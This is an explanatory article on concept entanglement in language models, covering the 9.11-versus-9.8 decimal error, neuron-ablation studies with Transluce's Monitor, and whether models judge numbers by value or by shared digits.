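# Concept entanglement in language models: how biased associations distort answers to quantity questions

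## What concept entanglement is

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. They get most everyday arithmetic and factual recall right, but they also make some odd mistakes with numbers. A well-known mistake is saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, even though 9.8 equals 9.80. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) reproduces a case in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model Alibaba released in 2024, made this mistake.

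One proposed explanation is that such pairs also look like dates or Bible verses, and September 11 comes after September 8. If that is right, the mistake is an example of concept entanglement, in which a model's answer about one concept shifts toward an associated concept that should not affect it. The target concept, which the question asks about, would then be decimal size, and the associated concept, which shifts the answer, would be dates. But the wrong answer alone does not show that this happened. Qwen2.5's written reasoning did not mention dates. The model compared the digits after the point and concluded that 11 is larger than 8. This doesn't rule out entanglement, because written reasoning does not always reflect the computation behind an answer. Much of the research on concept entanglement tries to tell such explanations apart.

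Quantity questions, whose answers are numbers, comparisons of numbers or numerical ratings, are useful for studying concept entanglement because a shift in the answer is easy to measure. A recall question asks for a figure, such as the area of Sapporo. A comparison question asks which of two things has more of something. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten open models questions like whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. A rating question asks for a score. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, had models score the grammar of sentences from −10 to +10, and found that the scores depended partly on whether the sentence described something good or bad. Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water.

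A model may also give a wrong number because it lacks the fact and guesses. Lehmann and colleagues checked for this by asking each model separately for the figures behind its comparisons. Ranking the pairs by those figures gave the right answer substantially more often than asking for the comparison directly, so missing knowledge could not explain the gap.

The model may also have all the information it needs and make a mistake in working out the answer. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports a test in which Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, had to pick the larger of two numbers below 1,000 that differed in a single digit, such as 121 and 171. Such pairs have no obvious associated concept that could bias the answer, but the model picked the wrong number in 3 to 8 percent of cases, depending on which digit differed.

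The same question can also get different answers on different runs, because models usually choose each next piece of text partly at random. Researchers can turn the randomness off by always taking the most probable piece, as Cho and colleagues did, but incidental features of the prompt still matter. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's failure on 9.8 and 9.11 depends on the prompt's format, and compares versions with and without a "Q:" in front of the question. Cho and colleagues addressed the problem by having each model rate random batches of ten sentences, a hundred times over, to see how much a sentence's score varies with the others in its batch.

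### A working test

When concepts are entangled, the model's error changes with the associated concept. Researchers can test for this by varying only that concept, keeping the true answer fixed, and measuring how much the model's answer changes.

Every number in this example is invented. A tester tells a model that the town of Marrow has 16,000 households with an average of 2.5 people each, and asks how many people live there. The answer is 40,000. One version of the prompt also gives the town's area as 15 square kilometres, and the other gives it as 150. The area is irrelevant because the household figures already determine the answer. The tester runs each version 50 times and averages its answers.

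| What happens in the model (invented figures) | Mean answer, 15 km² | Mean answer, 150 km² | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | 40,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| Consistent slip in the multiplication | 36,000 | 36,000 | 0 |
| Entanglement of population with area | 36,000 | 44,000 | 8,000 |

A model with the consistent slip is wrong every time but shows no entanglement. The entangled model's answers average exactly 40,000 over the two versions, so its errors cancel out, but the difference in area still changes its answer by a fifth of the true population.

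The prompt supplies all the necessary information, so missing knowledge can't explain the shift. To check whether chance could, the tester compares the shift with the ordinary spread of the answers. If single answers have a standard deviation of 5,000, the difference between two averages of 50 answers has a standard error of 5,000 × √(2/50) = 1,000. A shift of 8,000 is eight standard errors, far more than chance would be likely to produce. The shift could still come from anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward itself whatever it refers to, because the prompts differ in the numeral 15 or 150 as well as in the area. Another pair of prompts that gives 15 or 150 as a bus route number would show whether the area matters or only the numeral.

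For comparison questions, the shift is a change in how often the model picks one option, and for ratings it is a change in points. Cho and colleagues' experiment follows the same plan. They took 17 sentences about acts ranging from very immoral to very moral and wrote four versions of each, with increasingly many grammatical errors but the same meaning, so that morality and grammar varied independently across the 68 sentences. Human raters scored grammar and morality almost independently, with a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation in Qwen2.5 7B's scores was 0.46.

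The correlation was still 0.40 when Cho and colleagues selected sentences that were equally predictable to the model at every level of grammar. They controlled for predictability because bad grammar and terrible deeds are both rare in text, so the model might have been reacting to rarity in general.

### Sound inference and distortion

Associations often help people make better guesses. Someone who knows only that a town covers a large area should guess a larger population than for a small one. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues, 2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.574 between area and population across 9,722 places in the database Wikidata. For a place one standard deviation above average in the ranking by area, the best linear guess is therefore about 0.57 standard deviations above average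 in the ranking by population. This inference is sound, although it will badly overestimate the population of the occasional large, sparsely populated municipality.

The association distorts the answer when it outweighs better knowledge that the model has. The prompt about Marrow contains enough information to work out the population, so area should get zero weight. The association also distorts the answer when the model gives it more weight than the real correlation warrants. If the model knew only the area, it would be reasonable to guess above average, but 0.9 standard deviations above would be too high.

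A mountain's fame can be hard to separate from its height. As Lehmann and colleagues point out, people remember Mount Everest because it is the tallest peak, so a model that always chose the more famous mountain would often be right and would appear knowledgeable. To address this, they used a set of questions in which choosing the more famous option gave the correct answer in exactly half the comparisons.

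Inference is also hard to tell from distortion when a model only partly knows the answer. If it vaguely remembers a town's population, it can reasonably adjust its estimate a little based on the town's area. To call a shift a distortion, one needs some idea of what the model could have answered without the association. The natural way to find out is to ask for the figure directly, but the association may already have affected that figure too.

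Ratings have no true value, so Cho and colleagues used human norms as the baseline and defined entanglement as any correlation a model shows beyond what people show. This works well for grammar. It is less reliable in their experiment on economic value, where they placed objects of different prices, such as a $25 Casio or a $7,500 Omega watch, in the background of the same moral and immoral scenes. Qwen2.5 7B's economic ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with morality and only 0.24 with the real price. However, the benchmark was the object's retail price, with no human ratings of economic value for comparison, and it isn't obvious what the economic value of a sentence about donating a kidney would be. Some of the correlation could come from a different reading of the question.

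The effect of morality varies among newer models. It influenced grammar ratings largely in open models, and not in the closed models that Cho and colleagues tested. But it also affected economic ratings in closed models, including the March 2026 version of GPT-5.4 nano, whose ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with morality and 0.60 with the real price.

### The parts of a model

Tests like these show that an answer shifts. Researchers look inside the model to find out why, and explaining that work requires some vocabulary.

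A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or short runs of digits. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 9.11 often becomes the three tokens 9, the decimal point and 11. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the token in its context. The layers contain neurons, small units that each compute one value from the hidden state and pass it on.

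A property such as population may correspond to a direction in the hidden state, and rarely belongs to a single neuron. A direction is a particular weighted combination of the numbers in the hidden state, and a larger population puts the hidden state further along it. A few directions together form a subspace. The general claim that models represent concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes it and some of the evidence for it. Finding a direction can be simple. Cho and colleagues averaged the hidden states for 48 sentences about good acts and for 48 sentences about bad acts, and used the difference between the two averages as the direction for morality.

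A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read a property off hidden states. For instance, a probe trained on the hidden states and populations of a thousand cities can learn which combination of hidden-state values best predicts population. Attribution estimates how much an internal component contributes to a particular output, often by calculating how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in the component. Ablation switches a component off, or removes a direction from the hidden state, to see whether the answer changes. Steering strengthens or weakens a component or direction to change the answer.

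### Entangled representations and entangled answers

If a probe for area also predicts population, the two overlap in the model's hidden states, but this doesn't show that the model mixes them up when it answers. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care about what the presence of information in a network can prove. A probe can also score well by memorising individual words, so researchers train probes on random labels as a control.

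Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared what a probe reads from a model's hidden states with what the model uses to answer. They studied truth and falsehood, not quantities, in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. They decomposed its hidden states into 16,384 components, then listed those that mattered most to a probe for truth and, using attribution, those that mattered most to the model's answer of true or false. The two lists shared only about 12 percent of their entries. Ablating the shared components flipped the answer in 13 to 27 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for components that mattered only to the probe and 1 percent for random components. The gap narrowed when they chose components on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, with shared components flipping 12 percent of answers and probe-only components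 8.5 percent. So the probe-only components have some influence, but reading the probe's weights is a poor way to find what drives the answer.

Something similar happens with quantities. Takagi and colleagues added irrelevant numbers to prompts for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. They found that the numbers disturbed the models' hidden states, but that less of the disturbance reached the answer in larger models.

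The inference also fails in the other direction. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied two small open models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and found internal features that mostly predicted one concept each, such as tense or sentiment. Steering one of these features still often changed several concepts in the model's output.

A claim about answers therefore needs evidence from answers, preferably from an intervention. Cho and colleagues provide both, since ablating the direction for morality repaired the entangled ratings. However, removing the direction once gave unreliable results in their checks, so they subtracted it twice. This flips the hidden state to the opposite side, which is closer to steering along the direction than to removing it. Such interventions require access to the model's internals, which outsiders have only for open models, so their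 evidence about closed models is behavioural.

### Other meanings of the word

The phenomenon has no standard name, and researchers use "entanglement" for several related things. Mueller and colleagues use "concept entanglement" for cases where one internal feature predicts several concepts. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses the same phrase for the similarity between the direction for one concept and the hidden states for another. *Stories in Space* (2026) uses "steering entanglement" for cases where steering one concept unintentionally shifts another, and Takagi and colleagues describe "multi-attribute entanglement" among the numerical properties of a single entity. These uses mostly concern a model's internals or the effects of intervening on it, which may or may not include a wrong answer. Cho and colleagues' "value entanglement" is closest to the phenomenon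 because it starts from the ratings themselves.

"Conceptual entanglement" means something different in quantum cognition, a field that uses the mathematics of quantum physics to describe how people combine concepts. Veloz, Zhao and Aerts (2019), in *Measuring Conceptual Entanglement in Collections of Documents*, count two concepts as entangled when data about their combination violate the CHSH inequality. Under this inequality, a certain sum of four averages must lie between −2 and 2 if a single classical probability model can account for all the data. In one experiment, 81 people chose the best examples of "the animal acts" from options such as a horse that whinnies and a bear that growls, and the sum was 2.42. Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language*, put the same questions to ChatGPT and Gemini and also found violations. But these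 questions have no correct answer, so an association cannot lead the model to a wrong one.

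## Decimals read as dates and Bible verses

The mistake of saying that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9 became widely known in July 2024, when Bill Yuchen Lin, a researcher at the Allen Institute, and Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, drew attention to it on X. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral AI's model all made the mistake, according to The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024). The main evidence that it comes from concept entanglement emerged three months later, when researchers found that a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, got more decimal comparisons right after they switched off neurons associated with Bible verses.

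### Why verses and dates reverse the order

Two numbers separated by a point or colon can be a Bible reference, a date or a software version, as well as a decimal. In the Bible, 9:8 (chapter 9, verse 8) comes before 9:11. American dates put September 8 before September 11, and in countries that write the day first, 9.8 (9 August) also comes before 9.11 (9 November). Software versions use the same punctuation as decimals, but version 9.11 comes after 9.9. Liang (2025), in *9.9 vs 9.11*, therefore argues that the right answer depends on context.

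In all these systems, the part after the point is a whole number, so 9.11 comes after 9.8. In a decimal, the digits after the point are tenths and hundredths, so 9.8 equals 9.80 and is larger than 9.11. The two rules often agree. For example, both put 9.8 above 9.3 and 9.25 above 9.1. When one number has a single digit after the point and the other has two, the rules conflict only if the longer number has the smaller tenths digit.

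A model that always used the verse order would therefore get many comparisons right. For any given whole number, there are 801 pairs in which one decimal part is from 1 to 9 and the other is from 10 to 99, excluding nine ties such as 9.8 and 9.80. The verse order is right for 441 of them, or 55 percent. So a score near half can come from consistently following the wrong rule as well as from guessing.

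### How Monitor finds suspicious concepts

Transluce, a non-profit lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems, released an interface called Monitor in October 2024. It shows which of a model's neurons respond to a text and lets users strengthen or suppress them. Kevin Meng, Vincent Huang and colleagues (2024) presented it in a technical demonstration, *Monitor*, using Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One of their case studies was the comparison of 9.8 and 9.11.

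The model has 458,752 neurons, 14,336 in each of its 32 layers, so people cannot examine them one at a time. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used language models to describe them all. They ran a large collection of chatbot conversations and web pages through Llama, and for each neuron kept the excerpts on which its activation, the value it computes, was highest. A second model read ten to twenty of these excerpts, with the most active tokens marked, and proposed a short description of what they had in common. It did this 25 times for each neuron. A third model then tried to predict the neuron's activation on new excerpts, using only one description at a time, and the description that gave the best predictions went into the database.

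Activations can also be negative, so Choi and colleagues described the lowest values separately. One neuron had its highest activations on text about the US east coast and its lowest on text about the west coast. The whole procedure cost about $0.046 per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for the model. Activations predicted from the descriptions had an average correlation of 0.61 with the real ones, compared with 0.55 for descriptions that people wrote for a sample of neurons.

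Given a question and an answer, Monitor can rank the neurons by activation or by attribution. Ranking by activation lists the neurons that respond most strongly to the text, whether or not they affect the answer. Attribution multiplies a neuron's activation by a gradient, which measures how quickly the logarithm of the answer's probability rises as the activation rises:

attribution = activation × (change in log-probability per unit of activation)

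The product estimates how much the log-probability would fall if the activation were zero. In the following example, the model initially gives the wrong answer, 9.11, a probability of 0.60.

| Neuron (invented figures) | Activation | Gradient | Attribution | Estimated probability of 9.11 with the neuron off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

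Neuron A ranks first by activation, but neuron B matters ten times as much for the answer. The estimate assumes the gradient stays the same as the activation falls to zero, which often isn't true in a network with many layers. Researchers therefore use attribution to choose candidates, then switch those neurons off to see how the answer changes.

A list of several hundred neurons is still hard to read, so Monitor has an "AI linter", named after the tools that flag suspicious lines in code. The linter groups highly ranked neurons with related descriptions and flags groups that seem out of place. For 9.8 and 9.11, the main groups it flagged were related to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses. Users can then name a concept in ordinary words, and Monitor finds the neurons whose descriptions match and changes them together.

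### What happened when the neurons were off

Meng and colleagues tested the suspected neurons on 1,280 comparisons of decimals with the same whole part (X.Y against X.Z). They set the activations of 500 neurons, about 0.1 percent of the total, to zero and counted the model's correct answers.

| Neurons set to zero | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Random neurons | 54–57% |
| Neurons related to Bible verses | 76% |
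| Combined set of suspected concepts | 79% in the table, 77% in the text |

Turning off the Bible-verse neurons cut wrong answers by nearly half, from about 576 to about 307. If the comparisons were independent, the standard error of each score would be a little over one percentage point. The comparisons resemble one another, so the true uncertainty is larger, but an improvement of 21 points is still hard to attribute to chance. Turning off the combined set added only one to three more points, depending on which of the two published figures is right. The other concepts' contributions were therefore either small or mostly overlapped with that of the Bible-verse neurons.

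Accuracy was 100 percent when the second number had only one digit after the point. This fits the verse explanation, because verse order and decimal order agree on pairs like 9.8 and 9.3. It also fits any other explanation in which the model compares the digits after the point as whole numbers. The baseline of 55 percent equals the score a model would get by always using verse order on pairs of one-digit and two-digit decimals. That may be a coincidence, because the score depends on which pairs a test contains.

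### How far the Bible explanation holds

The experiment shows that some of Llama's neurons contributed to the mistake, since switching them off removed many errors and switching off random neurons did not. It is less clear that they contributed because the model was treating the numbers as Bible verses. Meng and colleagues themselves raised several doubts about this explanation.

The first is that the improvement may come from less noise. The question about 9.8 and 9.11 activates neurons for many concepts at once, and suppressing any large active group might make the comparison easier, whatever the group represents. The random neurons are a weak control for this, because many of them were probably almost inactive on these questions. A better control would be 500 neurons with equally high activations and attributions, but with descriptions unrelated to verses, dates or versions.

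Neurons related to climbing come closest to such a control. They fired on the question but did not affect the answer, which suggests that an active but irrelevant concept does not always do harm. They also show why activation alone is poor evidence of a cause. American rock-climbing grades follow the same order as Bible verses, with 5.11 harder than 5.8, so someone who saw only the list of active neurons could have attributed the error to climbing grades just as convincingly.

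Neurons can also have several functions. One whose description mentions Bible verses might respond more generally to pairs of whole numbers separated by punctuation, and chapter and verse references could be the clearest examples in the text that Choi and colleagues used. In that case, the ablation would have weakened a general rule for ordering such pairs. Choi and colleagues acknowledged a related problem with their descriptions, which come from the excerpts with the highest activations. Neurons with high attribution often have more moderate activations on the text in question, so their descriptions may not explain a moderate response to 9.11.

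Meng and colleagues also tested the concepts on the same examples they used to find them. Neurons that happen to matter on one set of comparisons will tend to look important when they are ablated on that set. Similarly, in Tiwari and colleagues' study of truth and falsehood, the advantage of the selected components shrank on statements that were not used to select them. Choosing the neurons on half of the comparisons and measuring accuracy on the other half would be a stronger test.

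Testing different numbers could also help show whether Bible verses cause the error. Nobody writes 9.45 for a date, but Luke 9:45 is a real verse. No book of the Bible has more than 150 chapters, so 250.8 and 250.11 cannot be verses, although they could still be version numbers. If verses were responsible, the error should be less common when the number before the point is above 150, and switching off the Bible-verse neurons should help less. If the model had instead learned a general rule for numbers separated by a point, the error rate and the effect of switching off those neurons should both stay about the same. This comparison would be a version of the working test for entanglement.

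Jacob Steinhardt, one of Transluce's founders, presented the result more confidently in the abstract of *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, a talk at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024. He listed why models often say that 9.8 is smaller than 9.11 among the behaviours his team had used Monitor to understand. The ablation supports a narrower claim, that a group of neurons with Bible-related descriptions accounts for roughly half of one model's errors on one set of questions.

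It is also easy to find a plausible explanation after the fact. A reader who commented on Transluce's founding letter asked Llama how many times the letter r appears in "berry", and Llama answered zero. Monitor showed clusters of neurons for currency and Indian cities, which the reader connected with "Rs", the abbreviation for rupees. After the reader suppressed those clusters, Llama correctly answered two. But this is an anecdote about one question, and the reader reported no comparison with random neurons, so a different intervention might also have changed the answer.

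### Later studies of the same mistake

Sandoval's *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, the most detailed later study of the error, explains it differently. It found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" correctly when the question ended with "Answer:". The model was always wrong with "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it, and wrong 95 percent of the time in the usual chat format.

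The two numbers have the same associations with verses and dates in every format, so these associations can't be the whole explanation. The format may affect how strongly the model uses them, or it may affect the comparison in some unrelated way. The finding also means Monitor's 55 percent baseline may depend on the exact wording of the question.

To find the cause, Sandoval looked at the model's attention heads, which control how much information each token takes from the tokens before it. He recorded the attention pattern at layer 10 while the model answered correctly, then inserted it into a run with the "Q:" format, and the model gave the right answer. Inserting the pattern from the failing format into the successful one produced the mistake. He reported that any eight of the layer's 16 even-numbered heads were enough to fix the answer, that seven were never enough, and that odd-numbered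 heads never helped.

These claims about individual heads need independent confirmation, because the paper contradicts itself in several places:

- The introduction states that the repair needs all 32 heads, while the abstract states that eight are enough. A figure shows single even-numbered heads succeeding on their own.
- Sandoval describes the repair as successful for four of five pairs of decimals. In his table, the mistake appears in only two of the five, and the repair works for one of those, 9.8 and 9.11.
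- One appendix prints the "Q:" format as the prompt that reliably gives the right answer. In the main text, it is the prompt that always fails.

The 1,000 repetitions behind the main results add little evidence beyond a single run. Sandoval turned off the randomness in the model's choice of words, so repeating a prompt should give the same answer every time.

Llama correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12 in both formats, although these numbers look as much like verses or dates as 9.8 and 9.11 do. It failed on 10.9 and 10.11 in the "Q:" format. So not every date-like pair causes the error, but the five pairs in the table are too few to tell which property of the numbers matters.

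Sandoval also used Monitor's code to look for responsible neurons, and chose eight that were more active in the failing chat format. Steering their activations toward the values from a successful run did not fix the answer. Most had nearly the same activation in both runs, and one measured 1.68 when the answer was right and 1.80 when it was wrong. This shows that a small group of neurons can differ in activity between the two runs without being enough to explain the error. It doesn't refute Meng and colleagues' result, since they suppressed 500 neurons chosen by meaning.

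*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) gives more reason for caution about single heads. It examines wrong plus and minus signs in mathematical answers from Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Switching off one attention head at a time never changed the sign, and the most influential head had less than 7 percent of the combined effect of the layers' neurons. In the Qwen model, switching off all the attention in layer 77 corrected none of the 44 errors used to find the mechanism and none of 147 others. However, sign errors may have a different cause from decimal errors, and removing attention differs from replacing it with a pattern that worked.

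The model may represent the numbers more accurately than its answers suggest. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), models compared numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Their stated answers were right only 50 to 70 percent of the time, while probes read the comparison from their hidden states much more accurately. Llama's success after a small change to the prompt suggests a similar gap for decimals. However, scientific notation is not obviously connected with verses or dates, so a gap between what a model represents and what it answers is not in itself a sign of entanglement.

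A simpler explanation, which Ni gives in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, is that the model compares the last tokens of the two numbers. It concludes that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 because the token 11 is larger than the token 9. Verse order predicts the same answer for a pair like this. Both explanations could be true, because a model could have learned from the many verses, dates and version numbers in its training text to compare the parts of a number separately.

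Transluce has since developed better ways to identify influential neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two attribution methods on Llama 3.1 8B. Integrated gradients, the older method, averages the gradient at several points between a baseline and the neuron's actual activation, so it does not assume that the gradient stays constant. RelP, the newer method, replaces the network's nonlinear operations with linear approximations that match the network on the given input. It needs only one calculation, while integrated gradients needed ten in the paper's setup.

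Arora and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement, as in choosing "are" after "The parents". Using RelP, they found about 200 neurons that almost completely controlled the choice. When they replaced the activations of all the other neurons with their averages, the model's preference for the right verb barely changed. When they replaced those of the 200 instead, the preference almost disappeared. They used averages because setting neurons to zero can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Meng and colleagues used zeros in their decimal test, so repeating it with averages would show whether the improvement depends on using zeros.

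### Whether current models still make the mistake

Models that reason before answering can avoid the mistake, but only if one of their steps lines up the digits by place value, for example by writing both numbers with the same number of decimal places. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) gives an example from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. Asked to compare 8.11 and 8.9, it rewrote 8.9 as 8.90 and gave the right answer. In the example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization*, the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also reasoned in writing but compared 11 with 8.

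The difference also appears in reports about GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. In *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported that the chat version without reasoning failed to solve 5.9 = x + 5.11. One got the correct answer, 0.79, after telling the model to write the numbers with the same number of decimal places. Another objected that such hints should be unnecessary, because even the smallest GPT-5 model, on its lowest reasoning setting, solved the problem nearly every time. These reports are informal, but the problem is useful because it requires the model to work with decimals without asking it which is larger.

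Newer models usually seem to get the famous question right. In Opper's *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, a poll by an AI company, all four models tested, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, answered no. Each model answered only once, though, and the question has been so widely discussed that the models may have learned the answer from their training data.

*Which one is larger?* (2025), a personal log of such tests, switched to 3.11 and 3.9 for this reason. After trying GPT-5, the author concluded that the question was badly designed and decided to add the words "as decimals". The new numbers are also ambiguous, since Python 3.11 is a later version than Python 3.9. Without the added words, a model that answers 3.11 may have interpreted the question differently rather than made an arithmetic error.

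In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni writes that state-of-the-art models frequently make mistakes such as putting 9.11 above 9.9. But his larger experiments, on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3, covered decimals in general and did not score such pairs separately. Claude remained accurate on much longer decimals than the other two models.

Ni also ran Gemini 3 with minimal and high reasoning. On inputs longer than the standard ones, high reasoning raised accuracy by about 29 percentage points on tasks that require a procedure, such as arithmetic, but by only about 9 points on a group of tasks that includes comparing sizes and converting between formats. High reasoning used about 21 times as many tokens per question as minimal reasoning.

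None of these newer tests looks at neurons, so they cannot show whether verses or dates still affect the models' answers.

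## Numbers compared as strings of digits

Besides dates and verse references, digits can stand for labels. The digits in "911 grams" give a magnitude, so 912 grams is almost the same amount, but in "call 911" they are a label, and 912 is the wrong number. Magnitudes are similar when their values are close, while labels are similar when they share characters, as 911 and 811 do. Both uses look the same in a model's training text, so the model has to infer from context which one applies. If it confuses them, its answers to questions about size may shift toward numbers that only look similar.

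Arithmetic mistakes give a first hint that this happens. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* notes that wrong answers often differ from the right one in a single digit, in any position. If a sum comes to 833, a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. Individual digits could be read accurately from the hidden states of two models, but the value of the whole number could not. Changing the internal representation of a digit often changed the number accordingly. These results suggest that the models represent digits separately, but they don't show whether the models also use digits to judge how close two numbers are.

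### Edit distance and numerical distance

In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing models' judgments with two measures of distance. Edit distance, also known as Levenshtein distance, treats numbers as strings and counts the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. The edit distance between 200 and 100 is 1, because only the first digit has to change.

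The other measure treats them as magnitudes, on a logarithmic scale:

numerical distance = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|)

For positive numbers, this equals the difference divided by the larger number, so the distance between 1 and 2 is 0.5, while the distance between 501 and 502 is about 0.002. Marjieh and colleagues add 0.0001 to both numbers because zero has no logarithm. They chose a logarithmic measure because people distinguish large numbers less finely than small ones. Language models may do the same. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) found that the hidden states of several open models also represent large numbers as closer together, on a roughly logarithmic scale.

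Which of two numbers is closer to a third can depend on which of the two distances is used. In one of Marjieh and colleagues' examples, the target is 331 and the options are 231 and 357.

| Option | Difference from 331 | Numerical distance | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 231 | 100 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 357 | 26 | 0.07 | 2 |

As a number, 357 is much closer. As a string, 231 is closer, because it differs from 331 in only one digit.

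### Similarity ratings from six models

Psychologists often study how people represent a set of things by asking how similar each pair is. This method also works on closed models because it needs only their answers, not access to their internals. Marjieh and colleagues applied it to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral-8x22B and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, all released in 2024. Each model rated the similarity of every pair of integers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, which took a million ratings per model, and averaged the results.

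They write that they stopped at 999 because each integer up to that point is a single token in these models. If so, 331 and 231 share no tokens, and any effect of their shared digits comes from what the model has learned about the tokens. But Mixtral may not encode each of these integers as a single token. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, found that Mistral-7B, a smaller model from the same company, splits numbers into separate digits.

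Marjieh and colleagues then used regression to predict the ratings from the two distances and measured the explained variance, the share of the variation in the ratings that the distances account for. They repeated this with prompts that wrote the numbers as int(331) or str(331), which in Python mark a value as an integer or as text. The last column is the explained variance for both distances together minus that for numerical distance alone.

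| How the prompt wrote the number | Both distances | Numerical alone | Edit alone | Added by edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 331 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| int(331) | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| str(331) | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

Numbers that are close in value often share digits, as 331 and 332 do, so the figures for each distance alone partly count the same variation. The last column therefore better shows how much the digits matter apart from the numbers' values. They matter most when the prompt marks the numbers as text, and still matter a little when it marks them as integers. Replacing the logarithmic distance with the plain difference lowered the combined figure for ordinary numbers from 0.73 to 0.57.

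These are averages over models that differed a lot. For Llama 3.1 70B, numerical distance alone explained 0.78 of the variation and edit distance 0.11. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.43 and 0.36.

Marjieh and colleagues also wrote the numbers in base 4 and base 8 for GPT-4o and the two Llama models. They reasoned that if the models respond to the shared digits themselves, the effect should persist in unfamiliar number systems. It did, and in base 4 edit distance became the better predictor for both larger models (0.43 against 0.30 for GPT-4o, and 0.37 against 0.34 for Llama 3.1 70B). However, base 4 also makes the values harder to work out. For example, 999 becomes 33213, and a model that can't convert this has little besides the digits to compare. Some of the shift may therefore reflect an inability to convert the numbers rather than entanglement.

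To see whether both kinds of distance are present inside a model, Marjieh and colleagues trained two linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B, one to predict the numerical distance between two numbers and the other to predict their edit distance. Each probe was trained on 9,500 pairs and used the hidden state at the end of the prompt, just before the model gives its rating. On all pairs of numbers below 500, the correlation between predicted and actual distance was 0.92 for numerical distance and 0.65 for edit distance.

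Each probe also picked up some of the other distance. The numerical probe's predictions correlated at 0.39 with edit distance, and the edit probe's correlated at 0.53 with numerical distance. The true distances correlate at only 0.27 with each other, so the probes did not separate them cleanly. The model itself may blend the two, or the edit probe, which was much less accurate, may have relied on numerical distance where it could not decode the digits. As with other probes, the result does not show which information the model uses for its answer.

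Cacioli found a similar balance between numerical size and digits by measuring distances between hidden states directly, without training probes. In models of about the same size, the logarithm of a number explained 55 to 63 percent of the variation in these distances, and its digit count explained 8 to 15 percent. Digit count is a cruder measure than edit distance, though, because it doesn't distinguish 331 from 987.

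### What "similar" means

A model that rates 331 and 231 as very similar has not made a mistake, because the question doesn't specify the kind of similarity and a person might reasonably notice that the numbers share two digits. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) also reviews experiments in which people comparing the sizes of two-digit numbers processed the tens and units separately. Human ratings would show how much weight on digits is normal, but Marjieh and colleagues did not collect any. Cho and colleagues count an effect as entanglement only if it goes beyond human norms, so without those ratings, the 0.12 that edit distance adds could be entanglement or an ordinary reading of the question.

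The int() prompt narrows the meaning, and the contribution of edit distance fell from 0.12 to 0.08. But the question is still how similar the numbers are. Marjieh and colleagues therefore also asked GPT-4o how close the numbers were, which suggests size more strongly. The ratings moved in the same direction as with int(), although shared digits still had some effect, especially among larger numbers. They compared these patterns only by eye, so it isn't clear how much of the effect was left.

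Ambiguity therefore probably explains part of the first result. To test whether digits also matter when the question has a right answer, Marjieh and colleagues gave the models a practical decision to make.

### The test-tube problem

The models had to imagine needing a compound at a certain concentration, such as 785 parts per million. They then had to choose which of two test tubes, one with 685 parts per million and the other with 791, provided the "most similar concentration" to the required dosage. The question still uses the word "similar", but sharing digits with the required dosage doesn't help someone who needs the compound, so 791 is the only sensible answer.

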